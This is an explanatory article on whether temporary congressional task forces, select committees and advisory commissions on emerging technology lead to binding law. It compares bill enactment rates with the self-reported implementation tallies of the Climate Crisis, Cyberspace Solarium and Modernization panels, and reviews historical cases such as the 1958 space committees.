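# Do temporary congressional task forces on emerging technology produce binding law?

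## What task forces, select committees and standing committees may do

The United States Congress often responds to a new technology by setting up a temporary panel of members, who meet experts and companies for some months, publish recommendations and disband. In 2024, for example, a Senate working group published a policy roadmap on artificial intelligence in May, and a bipartisan House task force published its report on the subject in December. Such a panel may be called a task force, working group, select committee or commission, but the name does not reliably indicate what it may do. Nearly all of these panels can recommend legislation. Very few can send a bill to the full House or Senate for a vote, which is ordinarily done by the standing committees, the permanent committees that each handle a field of law. Whether a recommendation becomes binding law therefore depends a good deal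 on who may handle a bill, and at what stage.

In the early House, members commonly sent each proposal to a select committee, a temporary panel created for a limited purpose, which drafted the bill. By the Third Congress (1793–95) the House had created 350 select committees, according to the chapter *Committees* in House Practice, the House's procedural manual. Standing committees then took over, and the number of select committees fell to 35 by the 23rd Congress (1833–35). By the 106th (1999–2001) only the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence was left, and it works much like a standing committee. In *The Use of Task Forces in the House*, Oleszek (1999) attributes the change to the House's growing membership and increasingly complicated bills, both of which permanent committees handled better.

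*Committee Types and Roles* (2025), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists 20 standing committees in the House and 16 in the Senate for the 119th Congress (2025–26), with 174 subcommittees between them. The House has two select committees and the Senate four. Task forces are not counted because the Service treats them as informal groups.

### The path of a bill

A bill is proposed statutory text, so its drafters must decide which law to amend, which agency is to act, by what date and with how much money. A recommendation can leave these decisions open. For example, a grant program of either five million dollars or five billion would fulfill the recommendation that "Congress should support research on safer batteries."

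Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Members who serve on a task force can introduce one before or after it publishes, but serving on the task force gives them no additional right to do so. The bill then goes to the committee of jurisdiction, the standing committee responsible for the subject under the chamber's rules, and the task force has no further formal role.

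Congress calls sending a bill to committee "referral." In the House, the Speaker has the power to refer bills, though in practice the nonpartisan Parliamentarian decides where they go. A bill goes to every committee with jurisdiction over any of its provisions, and the Speaker names one of them the primary committee. The others may work only on the parts within their own jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* uses roads as an example. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles their construction, Appropriations the yearly funding, Ways and Means the gasoline tax that helps pay for them, and Energy and Commerce the safety of the cars. A new technology that touches medicine, banking and defense will probably involve more than four committees. The Senate usually sends a bill only to the committee whose subject predominates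 in it.

Permanent committees also gain jurisdiction through past referrals. Once a bill has gone to a committee, later bills of the same type tend to go there too, and when a bill becomes law, the House presumes that amendments to that law belong to the committee that originated it. Temporary panels generally do not gain jurisdiction this way, even when they receive bills. For example, after the House replaced a select committee on homeland security with a standing one in 2005, the Speaker announced that referrals to the old panel would set no precedent for the new one.

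Most bills die in committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can take up, and its chair decides which ones get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses speak for and against the bill, but the key step is the markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments and vote on them. If a majority then agrees, the committee reports the bill, meaning it approves the text and sends it to the full chamber. Subcommittees can do much of the preparatory work, but as a rule only the full committee can report a bill. The chair can also start the markup from a new draft instead of a bill that a member has introduced, which is one way for a task force's idea to be considered without a bill of its own.

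A reported bill goes on a calendar, and many never come to the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what comes up. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote, or they can ask the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats, to set terms for the debate. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions. A contested bill generally needs three-fifths of the senators, usually 60, to vote to end debate, a step called cloture, before a final vote that requires only a simple majority. Senators can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents that.

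The other chamber must then pass exactly the same text. Usually it accepts the bill as received. When it does not, the two houses trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group that negotiates a compromise and draws its members mainly from the standing committees that handled the bill. The President has ten days, Sundays excepted, to sign or veto the bill. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, though they rarely do. If the bill does not complete this process within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, a member must reintroduce it.

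Proposals can bypass the committee stage. Leaders can bring a bill to the floor that no committee has reported, and members can add a proposal to a larger bill that Congress is likely to pass, known as a vehicle. The most common vehicle for technology provisions is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Adding a proposal this way is fairly easy in the Senate, where amendments usually do not have to concern the subject of the bill. House amendments must, unless the Rules Committee's terms for the debate waive the requirement.

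A panel that cannot report bills does its formal work before the legislative process begins. Afterwards its members can cosponsor the proposal, vote for it and lobby their colleagues, and those who also sit on the committee of jurisdiction can push for it in markup. A panel's membership may therefore be a better guide to its prospects than its mandate. A task force named by party leaders has a further advantage because those leaders control the House schedule. In 1995 Speaker Newt Gingrich picked eight members to draft Medicare legislation outside the normal committee channels. Oleszek recounts other occasions in those years when the leadership bypassed the standing committees, a practice that committee chairs have resented under both parties.

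### Five kinds of panel

A select committee with legislative authority, which is the power to receive bills and report them, is the only kind of temporary panel that is part of the process by which a bill becomes law. The table compares it with the others.

| Panel | Who creates it and picks its members | Staff and money | Subpoena | Can it report bills? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
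| Leadership task force | Party leaders | Members' own aides; no committee budget | No | No | When the leaders choose |
| Task force inside a standing committee | The committee or its chair | Whatever the committee lends | Only through the committee | No | With the Congress, at the latest |
| Select committee without legislative authority | The chamber, by resolution; in the House the Speaker appoints members | Its own, if the chamber provides them | If the chamber grants it | No | With its final report or the end of the Congress |
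| Select committee with legislative authority | The same | Its own, or borrowed from the House and its standing committees | If the chamber grants it | Yes, on matters that the Speaker refers or the resolution names | Usually when Congress and the President have finished with the bill |
| Advisory commission | Congress, usually by statute; members can include private citizens and officials | As the statute provides | Only if the statute grants it | No | As the statute provides |

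Leadership task forces are easy to create, which is probably much of their appeal. The Speaker sets them up using the authority of a party leader, and aides to the chair and members do the staff work. Oleszek lists other uses besides writing laws: coordinating strategy, giving junior members something to do, and, in one case, improving Republican relations with Hollywood. He knew of no single source that recorded which task forces the leaders had formed, so anyone calculating a success rate would first have to compile that list.

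Informal task forces also cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, because House rules give subpoena power only to committees and subcommittees. This matters little when a task force wants to hear what technology companies would like from Congress, since they will readily volunteer that, but it matters more when the task force wants their internal safety records, which it can only request.

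Task forces within a committee "have no formal recognition or authority under the standing rules of the House" unless the House itself formally establishes them, according to House Practice. Leadership task forces are even further removed from the rules because they have no parent committee to draw powers from. The House rarely establishes a task force formally, but it did so in February 1997, when it created a bipartisan task force by unanimous consent to review its ethics process. It also suspended the filing of new ethics complaints for 65 days so that the group could work undisturbed (House Ethics Committee, 1997).

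Even a subcommittee, which the rules do recognize, cannot report a bill to the House without specific authority, and a committee task force ranks below a subcommittee. But the task force's members already sit on a committee that can report bills, and the chair who created it also chooses what that committee marks up. It therefore probably has the shortest route to a statute of any panel without formal powers, at least on subjects within a single committee's field.

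All select committees report their findings in a document, but most lack the separate power to report a bill. The House's Select Committee on Aging, for example, had to report to the House every year from 1975 to 1993 but had no legislative authority. According to House Practice, the House has created more than 40 select committees since 1946, mainly to investigate events or conditions. It has also created some to study a subject with a view to legislation, and "most select committees of this type lacked authority to report legislation". The House told them to assess existing law and recommend changes if they saw the need, which is about what a task force does.

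Select committees differ from task forces in their resources. The whole chamber creates a select committee, by vote or without objection. The committee can have its own budget and professional staff, and it can demand testimony where the House has specifically authorized an investigation. Standing committees need no such authorization, because the rules already let them investigate anything in their fields. A study committee can therefore build a much better factual record than a task force can, but it must pass that record to others to act on.

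Between 1974 and 2009 the House gave legislative authority to four temporary select committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Ad Hoc Select Committees with Legislative Authority*. Supporters usually argued that too many standing committees had jurisdiction over the subject for the House to legislate efficiently through all of them. The House confined each select committee to a particular bill, presidential message, subject or statute, and in most cases dissolved it once the bill had become law or failed. It also set out how the select committee would work with the standing committees, which in some cases did their own work on the bill first. Senate special and select committees may or may not receive the power to report legislation, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions About Committees*.

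An advisory commission resembles a select committee, but private citizens can serve on it alongside members of both houses and officials from other branches, as they could on the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress ordinarily creates a commission by statute, so setting one up usually requires passing a law. The commission's recommendations, however, are only advice. Commissioners who are not members of Congress cannot introduce legislation, so a member must sponsor any bill based on the recommendations, as with a task force.

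Joint committees, finally, have members from both houses and today mostly conduct studies or look after housekeeping such as government printing, without considering bills.

### What counts as binding law

A provision can become law without requiring anyone to do anything. Whether a panel produced binding law therefore depends on what the enacted text requires and of whom. Three grades of obligation are enough to classify these provisions.

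The strongest provisions put duties or prohibitions on private parties. For example, one federal statute makes it a crime for anyone, including a company, to corruptly obstruct a proper congressional inquiry, and prosecutors can enforce it in court.

Other provisions put duties on agencies. The Congressional Review Act requires federal agencies to submit new rules to Congress before the rules take effect, but this requirement puts no duty on citizens or companies. If an agency's duty is to write regulations, those regulations can later bind private parties, and much technology law works this way.

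Everything else permits, funds or asks for a study. An agency "may" set up a program, or a sum of money becomes available, or Congress expresses an opinion. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 contains a clause of the last sort, in which Congress gave its sense that each chamber should review its committee structure. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the clause did not require either chamber to do anything. (The House did act on it.)

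A study mandate, such as a statute ordering an agency to report to Congress within a year, belongs in the weakest grade. A strict reader could call it binding because the agency has a duty to report, but after the agency has done so nobody has to behave any differently. If study mandates counted as binding law, a panel could recommend ten more studies, see Congress order all ten, and claim a perfect record. Funding a large research program may well change more than a prohibition that no one enforces, so the grades measure only obligation, and importance needs a separate judgment.

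## How often recommendations and bills become law: the available counts

Most bills never become law, so a task force whose recommendations mostly fail may be doing no worse than congressional committees. Members of the 118th Congress (2023–25) introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law, and 274 of them (1.7 percent) did. The first figure adds the totals for 2023 in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) to those for 2024 in its *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The second adds the 34 public laws listed for the first year in the National Archives' *118th Congress* to the 240 in the National Archives list for the second year.

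The Congressional Record's summary tables sometimes miscount the bills that became law. The table for 2023 shows 63, with 40 from the Senate and 23 from the House, but the list printed a few pages later contains only 34, including 11 from the Senate. The 2024 table shows 237, three too few. The Congressional Data Coalition's *More on counting laws and discrepancies in the Resume of Congressional Activity* describes an earlier summary, for the 112th Congress (2011–13), that omitted 45 laws. Counting by law number, as the National Archives does, avoids the problem.

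The share of bills and resolutions that become law has been falling. According to Politico Pro's *Government Productivity*, members introduced 13,556 in the 115th Congress (2017–19) and 443 laws resulted, a rate of 3.3 percent. The rate fell to 2.1 percent in the 116th. Comparable totals in LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* give 2.0 percent for the 117th and 1.4 percent for the 118th. These rates are slightly low because both sources include resolutions that cannot become law. Members now introduce far more measures than in 2017 and pass far fewer. The current Congress, the 119th, had produced 149 laws by November 23, 2026, according to the National Archives' *Public Laws*, out of almost 20,000 measures, with about six weeks left.

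Many of the bills in the denominator were never serious attempts to legislate. Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona introduced 521 funding bills on one day in March 2023, and none advanced. They make up 3 percent of everything introduced in that Congress. Other bills are meant to state a position, or repeat a colleague's bill in slightly different words.

Bills that a committee approved may be a better baseline. In the 118th Congress, House and Senate committees together reported 1,404 of their own chambers' bills and joint resolutions, or 8.5 percent of those introduced. If all 274 laws had come from this group, 19.5 percent of reported measures would have become law. The real share must be lower, because Congress passes many laws that no committee reported. The Congressional Record's table of laws shows a committee report for only 10 of the first 24 laws of 2023.

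The other 14 included two laws naming veterans' clinics, two stopgap spending laws and the bill that raised the debt ceiling. The House sent the debt ceiling bill to fourteen committees, none of which reported it, and it became law five days after its introduction. If the proportion from those first 24 laws held for the whole Congress, about 8 percent of reported measures became law. Those 24 laws are a small sample from a slow year, so the share was probably between about 8 and 20 percent.

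Older figures are higher, mainly because the counts start later in the legislative process. *Senate Committee Activity* (Petersen and Beth, 2001) tracks the measures sent to Senate committees from 1973 to 2000. In 1999–2000, the committees reported about one in five, and 10.43 percent became law. These totals include a House bill only if the House had already passed it, which leaves out thousands of failed bills.

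Petersen and Beth report that 744 of 7,132 referred measures were enacted. Their table of referrals for that Congress adds up to 3,568, almost exactly half, so they probably counted each measure twice. The percentage would be the same either way. Double counting would also explain how 744 measures became law in a Congress that passed 580 laws, a gap they attribute to bills folded into larger ones.

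They also found that reporting rates varied widely between committees, for reasons unrelated to effort. The Finance Committee received more than a quarter of the measures referred in 1999–2000 but accounted for less than 3 percent of those reported, because it screens many small tax and tariff bills. In 1991–92 the Judiciary Committee accounted for 63 percent of the House measures that Senate committees reported, largely because it handled resolutions commemorating particular days.

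### Bills that become law inside other bills

The official totals credit only the bill whose number ends up on the law, which can be badly misleading. Charles Rangel of New York introduced H.R. 3590 as a seven-page bill offering mortgage assistance to service personnel. Congress replaced its contents with the 900-page Affordable Care Act and passed it, so by the usual method of counting, Rangel is the sponsor of the health care law.

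*More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) counts "hitchhiker" bills, which this method misses because they become law as provisions of other bills. The technique resembles plagiarism detection. For example, an earlier study compared each section of the Affordable Care Act with each section of every bill that failed in the same Congress, and found hundreds of matches. Many were with bills by Republicans, none of whom voted for the law. One of those bills, on nursing home transparency, had come out of years of bipartisan committee work.

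For the 2020 article, the three scholars searched two decades of legislation for whole bills inserted into other bills. Their LegBranch summary, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, reports that about half of all bills that become law do so as part of another bill. If that still holds, the 118th Congress enacted nearly 550 bills rather than 274, and its enactment rate was about 3.3 percent rather than 1.7 percent.

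This is still a small number. Counting hitchhikers doubles the number of members who can claim at least one success, and the additional successes belong disproportionately to members of the minority party and members without leadership posts. Casas and colleagues also found that more Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. One cause is the constitutional rule that revenue bills must begin in the House, so a senator can get a tax proposal enacted only through a House bill. A task force member who chairs no committee is in much the same position, because chairs and party leaders control the agenda and mostly reserve it for their own bills.

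The method detects a hitchhiker only when a complete bill reappears within the same Congress. This limit matters a good deal for task forces because their recommendations often become law as a section or a paragraph, sometimes several years later, and the study would miss these cases. LegBranch acknowledges both gaps. So even the corrected rate understates how often a proposal, as opposed to a bill, gets into law.

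### Panels that tracked their own recommendations

None of these counts covers task forces as a class. The Congressional Record, Petersen and Beth, and Casas and colleagues all track numbered bills, and a task force has no bills of its own. Oleszek also did not find a complete list of task forces to count from.

Three panels, two House select committees and an advisory commission, numbered their recommendations and tracked them afterwards. They are a biased sample because all three had official standing and someone who stayed on to do the counting. A group of members that met for six months, issued a report and saw nothing come of it has little reason to publish a count.

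#### The Select Committee on the Climate Crisis

The House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis published 715 recommendations in June 2020. Its majority staff counted more than 100 of these as law by mid-2021, or about 14 percent. In January 2022 the staff counted 201, or 28 percent. The House had passed 377 by then, or 53 percent, so roughly 176 had passed the House but not become law. By December 2022, just before the committee closed, the staff counted more than 300 as law, or at least 42 percent.

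That rate is high compared with 1.7 percent, but it depended on a few very large laws. *Solving the Climate Crisis 2022* (Office of Rep. Castor, 2022), written by the majority staff, credits the Inflation Reduction Act, the infrastructure law, the CHIPS and Science Act, the Energy Act of 2020, the yearly spending bills and the NDAA. The panel's count doubled in the months when Congress passed the infrastructure law and rose by another hundred in the year it passed the CHIPS and Inflation Reduction acts.

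Democrats held both chambers and the presidency throughout 2021 and 2022, and the Inflation Reduction Act passed without any Republican votes, so the majority party was enacting its own panel's recommendations. The Energy Act of 2020 is the exception, because it passed a Republican Senate and President Trump signed it. It probably accounts for much of the first hundred recommendations, so 14 percent may be a better guess than 42 percent for the share of such a panel's recommendations that would become law under divided government. That guess rests on only about a year of results.

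The Energy Act also shows how hard it is to assign credit. Much of its text came from bills that the Senate's energy committee had approved in 2019, before the climate panel had published anything. The staff could correctly record a recommendation as law even if the panel had nothing to do with its passage. Committees were probably also drafting some of the other provisions already, and good recommendations often repeat what experts have been telling everyone. The tally therefore can't be used to separate the proposals that passed because the panel made them from those that would have passed anyway.

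The staff who did the counting had an interest in a high number. Castor chaired the panel, and her office presents the 2022 document as an account of "historic progress made by House Democrats". This doesn't show that the staff invented anything, but they must have made many judgments about whether to count a law that did part of what they had asked for.

The tally also gives every recommendation the same weight, so a research program counts as much as a tax credit worth billions. The majority staff's list of achievements leans heavily toward tax incentives, grants and research. Their list of work for future Congresses includes a clean electricity standard and sales standards for zero-emission vehicles, which would have put duties on companies, the strongest of the three grades of binding law. The rate for recommendations that would have imposed duties could therefore be much lower than the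 overall rate of 42 percent.

Congress later undid some of this success. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Bills Which Have Become Public Laws* records that the reconciliation bill H.R. 1 became law on July 4, 2025. It ended the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for electric vehicles and home efficiency, shortened those for wind and solar power, and postponed until 2034 a charge on methane emissions, one of the few parts of that act that charged polluters directly. The select committee had closed by then and never revised its count. Finding how many of the 300 survive would require checking each one against the new law and deciding whether to count credits that end early.

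#### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to devise a strategy for defending the country in cyberspace. The commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020, and its later papers brought the total to 116. Congress then required annual reviews of the recommendations' status in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, and a successor project called CSC 2.0 has continued the reviews.

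According to the fifth review, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), the share of the commission's original 82 recommendations that the government had fully implemented rose from 22 percent in 2021 to 30.5 percent in 2022, 40.2 percent in 2023 and 47.6 percent in 2024. In 2025 it fell to 35.4 percent. The number of implemented recommendations rose from 18 in 2021 to 39 in 2024, then fell by about a quarter to 29 in 2025.

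These counts include more than enacted laws, because Ma treats a recommendation as implemented if it was in a law that passed, if the President issued an executive order, or if the government took "other definitive action". An administration can undo the last two without asking Congress. For example, the Biden administration re-established a center for combining intelligence on cyber threats, as the commission had advised, but in August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced she was shutting it down. The office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, still exists, and the Senate confirmed its third director that same month.

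A statute protects an office only partly, though. Congress also wrote the State Department's cyber bureau into law, but Ma reports that a reorganization has since scattered its experts and taken away resources. The main federal cyber defense agency still exists, but the White House proposed cutting about a third of its staff.

The project that keeps this count also campaigns for the commission's recommendations, so it has reasons to overstate progress, which makes the commission look effective, or to understate it, which supports the case for more money and authority. Its arithmetic also needs checking. Ma writes that the government has implemented or nearly implemented more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations, but the accompanying chart shows 42 implemented, and adding even the largest of the other categories brings the total to only 79, or 68 percent.

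One recommendation, that each chamber create a select committee to consolidate its work on cybersecurity, has made no progress in five years. Ma finds "no appetite" for it in Congress.

#### The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress

The House's Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress spent four years, through the end of 2022, studying how Congress works, and passed 202 recommendations with support from both parties. Most needed no statute, because the House can change its own rules and its offices can buy software or train staff without action by the Senate or the President.

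The panel closed 43 recommendations while it existed. A subcommittee of the House Administration Committee, a standing committee, took over the rest and closed 70 more in the next two years, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee Chairwoman Stephanie Bice Releases Modernization Accomplishments Subcommittee Print* (2024). That brought the total to 113 of 202, or 56 percent.

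An item can be closed without being carried out. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Congress* lists three reasons for closing an item: somebody carried it out, somebody solved the underlying problem another way, or the panel or its successor judged further action impossible or highly unlikely. Of the 113 closed items, the House had fully implemented 67 and partly implemented 20. Another 16 were still in progress with some other office, and 10 were resolved. At the end of 2024, the panel had a closure rate of 56 percent and a full implementation rate of 33 percent.

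The count has kept rising. The committee's *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* (2025) puts it at 132 in December 2025, and the Committee on House Administration's undated *Update on Closed Recommendations and New Initiatives* puts it at 136, or 67 percent.

The panel recommended that the House consider paying its staff twice a month instead of once, a switch that turned out to require a change in the law. The House's administrative office reviewed the idea in 2020 and commissioned a larger study in 2024. The subcommittee closed the item as not implemented, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress*. Of the recommendations still open, 18 belong to other committees or need the House leadership to act, according to the committee's *Modernization & Innovation*.

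The Modernization panel therefore offers almost no evidence about how often recommendations become law. Its record does suggest that follow-up matters, since a permanent subcommittee with authority over much of the subject closed about twice as many recommendations in four years as the temporary panel had, though slow projects also had more time to finish under the subcommittee.

### Comparing the rates

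| What is counted | Number | What counts as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and joint resolutions introduced, 2023–25 | 16,554 | Became law under its own number | 274 | 1.7% |
| Bills and joint resolutions reported by committees, 2023–25 | 1,404 | Became law under its own number | At most 274 | At most 19.5% |
| Climate Crisis recommendations, to December 2022 | 715 | Majority staff found it in a law | More than 300 | At least 42% |
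| Cyberspace Solarium recommendations, to October 2025 | 82 | A law, executive order or other definitive action | 29 | 35% |
| Modernization recommendations, to the end of 2024 | 202 | Fully implemented by any means | 67 | 33% |

The 25-fold gap in the last column doesn't show that the climate panel was 25 times as effective as the standing committees, because the panel's rate counts recommendations and the committees' rate counts bills. Suppose a task force recommends ten changes to the law on battery safety. Five members each introduce a bill containing all ten, the committee of jurisdiction reports one of the bills, and it passes. The success rate is ten out of ten for the recommendations and one out of five for the bills, though the text and the vote are the same. If the leaders put that text into the NDAA instead, the rate for the recommendations is still ten out of ten, but the rate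 for the bills is zero.

Panel tallies include provisions enacted inside other bills, while the official bill counts leave them out. Panel recommendations also have more time to become law. Each time a member reintroduces a bill in a new Congress, the earlier version counts as another failure. The climate panel's recommendations had two Congresses in which to become law, and the Solarium Commission's have had more than five years.

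Members and staff also choose recommendations from a larger set of ideas, which makes a recommendation more like a reported bill than an introduced one. The reported-bill rate is therefore the better benchmark, and it should include bills enacted inside other laws. If Congress enacts as many bills that way as it does on their own, and if committees had reported all of those bills, the ceiling of 19.5 percent would double to 39 percent. Both assumptions are generous, so the true figure is surely well below that. But 39 percent is close to the climate panel's 42 percent, and the panel worked in about the best political conditions a Democratic panel could have hoped for. It is unclear how much better it did than a standing committee would have done, if it did better at all.

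A fair test would compare the panel's recommendations on one subject, such as energy, with the separate proposals in the bills that the standing committees reported on it. A researcher would check which recommendations and proposals became law over the same years, in any bill, and whether each one binds anybody. The researcher would count separately any recommendations that match text a committee had already drafted, since the panel deserves little credit for them.

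The text-matching method that Casas and colleagues used could do much of this work for the bills but would have trouble with the recommendations. Software can trace a paragraph of statutory text from one bill to another, but a recommendation that Congress support research on safer batteries has no statutory text to trace. A person, preferably one who had not worked for the panel, would have to read the laws and decide whether they carried out each recommendation.

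## Select committees compared by whether they could report bills

None of the three panels that counted their own recommendations could report a bill. A few select committees could, and comparing them with the rest should help show whether that power matters. *Select Committees*, part of the House's procedural manual, has a table of 45 such committees, all but two of them created after 1946. The table gives each committee's dates, subject and reporting authority, and marks 26 as having no legislative authority. It covers only the House and does not trace recommendations into law. Two of its creation dates also look wrong. It gives March 25, 1958, for the space committee, where the House's official precedents have March 5, and April 12, 1975, for the offshore oil committee, where the Congressional Research Service has April 22.

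The House has usually chosen not to let select committees report bills, and this limit helped win votes to create them. *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 4* (U.S. Government Publishing Office) summarizes members' arguments for creating select committees. Besides the overlap between standing committees, members stressed that the subject was urgent and that a select committee could collect the facts "without encroaching on the established legislative prerogatives of the standing committees".

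The table below covers panels that dealt with technology or technical risk, defined loosely to include terrorism. It omits the Climate Crisis committee because the 300 or so successes its majority staff counted are spread across many laws.

| Panel | Existed | Could it report bills? | Resulting statute | Years from creation to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy | 1945–46 | Yes | Atomic Energy Act, August 1, 1946 | 0.8 |
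| House and Senate space committees | 1958–59 | Yes | National Aeronautics and Space Act, July 29, 1958 | 0.4 (House), 0.5 (Senate) |
| House committee on the Outer Continental Shelf | 1975–79 | Yes | Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act Amendments, September 18, 1978 | 3.4 |
| House Ad Hoc Committee on Energy | 1977–79 | Yes | The five laws of the National Energy Act, November 9, 1978 | 1.6 |
| House Select Committee on Homeland Security | 2002 | Yes | Homeland Security Act, November 25, 2002 | 0.4 |
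| Its successor of the same name | 2003–05 | Yes | None from the bills on which it had the lead | – |
| House committee on chemicals in food | 1950–53 | No | Pesticide law, 1954; food additives law, 1958; color additives law, 1960 | 4.1, 8.2 and 10.1 |
| House committee on export controls | 1961–62 | No | Additions to the Export Control Act, July 1, 1962 | 0.8 |
| House committee on government research | 1963–65 | No | None known | – |
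| House committee on technology transfer to China (Cox committee) | 1998–99 | No | Parts of the NDAA for fiscal year 2000, October 5, 1999 | 1.3 |
| House committee on energy independence and global warming | 2007–11 | No | An uncertain share of the Energy Independence and Security Act, December 19, 2007 | 0.8 |
| House committee on the Chinese Communist Party | 2023– | No | TikTok divestiture law, April 24, 2024 | 1.3 |

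It is easy to connect a statute to a select committee that handled the bill, but connecting one to a panel that could not report bills takes some judgment, because another committee always handled the legislation after the panel made its recommendation.

### The space committees of 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. That night, from his ranch in Texas, Senate majority leader Lyndon Johnson contacted Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. They decided that Johnson's own Preparedness Subcommittee should investigate. Senator Stuart Symington wanted the full committee to do it, but Johnson and Russell thought he would be too partisan. Glen Wilson, then a junior aide to Johnson, gave this account at a 1992 meeting of seven people who had worked on the law or advised on space at the time. NASA published the transcript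 as *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998).

Another aide, George Reedy, paid little attention to Sputnik at first. Then Charles Brewton, a Democratic strategist, visited him in Austin and told him the issue could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Reedy stayed up most of the night reading about space, and on October 17 he sent Johnson a long memorandum.

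The subcommittee began its hearings on November 25 and heard 73 expert witnesses in about six weeks, according to NASA. It belonged to a standing committee, so the first inquiry into the space program didn't need a special panel. On February 6, 1958, the Senate created the Special Committee on Space and Astronautics, with Johnson as chair. This committee could receive bills, and a National Archives file shows that the Senate sent it the space bill S. 3609.

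In late February, Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a civilian space agency built around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the government's aeronautical research body. He approved the plan on March 5, and his staff started on a bill, according to *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*, part of a NASA history. The same day, the House created its Select Committee on Astronautics and Space Exploration by voice vote. Majority Leader John McCormack chaired the 13-member committee, which could issue subpoenas and consider every bill on space exploration. The House asked it to report by June 1 if possible.

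The administration sent Congress its draft in April. The House passed McCormack's version on June 2, and the Senate passed its own on June 16. Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a text on July 15, and both chambers approved it the next day. Eisenhower signed it on July 29, 146 days after the House created its committee and less than ten months after Sputnik.

Congress changed the draft in several ways, and *Birth of NASA* gives most of the credit to Johnson, McCormack and Styles Bridges, the senior Republican on the Senate committee. The administration had proposed a large board to advise the head of the agency. Congress replaced it with a small council to advise the President, who would chair it. It also added a committee to pass information between NASA and the Defense Department, rewrote the patent rules, and allowed the agency to hire about 260 people outside the civil service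 system. Most of the act sets up the agency and gives it duties, but the patent rules went a little further by giving the government a claim to inventions that contractors made while working for NASA.

The House then created a standing Committee on Science and Astronautics on July 21, and the Senate created its own standing space committee three days later, according to the National Archives' *Congress and the Early Exploration of Space*.

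The participants disagreed about how much of this they had caused. Reedy called the Space Act one of only three or four major laws of the century to begin in Congress instead of the White House. Gerald Siegel, who effectively ran the Senate committee's staff, said there would have been no Space Act in 1958 without Johnson, though there might have been one in 1959 or 1960. Both men had worked for Johnson. Siegel also admitted that, while preparing for the 1992 meeting, he had discovered how ready the executive branch had been. Guyford Stever, who had advised the Air Force, thought that once countries had ballistic missiles, somebody was going to launch a satellite.

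The dates fit either account. Eisenhower approved his plan before the House had a space committee that could act on it, but more than three months after Johnson's hearings had started. Wilson pointed out that being majority leader gave Johnson much more leverage over the bill, and he would have held that post without a special committee.

### Other committees that handled a bill

When the Senate created its Special Committee on Atomic Energy in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the House already had a bill, drafted by the War Department, that gave the military a large role. The House Military Affairs Committee approved it after very brief hearings. Senators could not agree on which of their committees should handle atomic energy, and the special committee settled the dispute because the Senate sent it all bills on the subject. Its chair, Brien McMahon,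 a first-term Democrat who had proposed the committee, introduced a bill in December to put civilians in charge.

The committee reported McMahon's bill in April 1946, and the Senate passed it on June 1. The House added amendments that would have restored some military control, but negotiators removed most of them, and President Truman signed the bill on August 1. The act bound private parties more tightly than most technology laws have. It gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the fuel of reactors and bombs, and made passing on secret nuclear data a crime, punishable by death in the worst cases.

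The House's offshore oil committee moved much more slowly. John Murphy of New York, its future chair, introduced the bill it would handle on April 22, 1975, the day the House created the committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the sponsors had drafted the bill expecting the committee to exist. The Senate had already passed a similar bill in the previous Congress, and Murphy argued that at least six House committees had a claim to the subject.

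The committee missed its deadline, got two extensions, and reported in May 1976. The House passed the bill in July but voted 198 to 194 in September to send the compromise version back to House and Senate negotiators, and the bill died when that Congress ended. The next House re-created the committee in January 1977 and gave it the failed text. The bill passed its final House vote 335 to 18 and became law 20 months after the committee was re-created, with new safety rules for drilling and liability for oil spills.

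President Carter presented his energy plan to Congress on April 20, 1977, and the House created the Ad Hoc Committee on Energy the next day. Speaker Thomas "Tip" O'Neill had wanted a standing energy committee but could not get one. Five standing committees worked on the parts of Carter's bill in their own fields, with a July 13 deadline. The ad hoc committee could recommend amendments to their text but could not change it. Its Democrats met privately the day before each session to decide which amendments to accept, and they finished in three days.

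The House passed the energy bill on August 5, 1977, 106 days after creating the committee. The law took another 15 months. The Senate split the plan into five bills, and the two chambers negotiated for almost a year. Members on both sides thought the natural gas section would lose in a separate House vote, so the leaders sought a single vote on all five bills and won the procedural vote to allow it by 207 to 206. Carter signed what *Congressional Quarterly* described as "remnants" of his original proposal, but they still imposed duties on companies, including price ceilings for natural gas and limits on burning oil and gas in new power plants.

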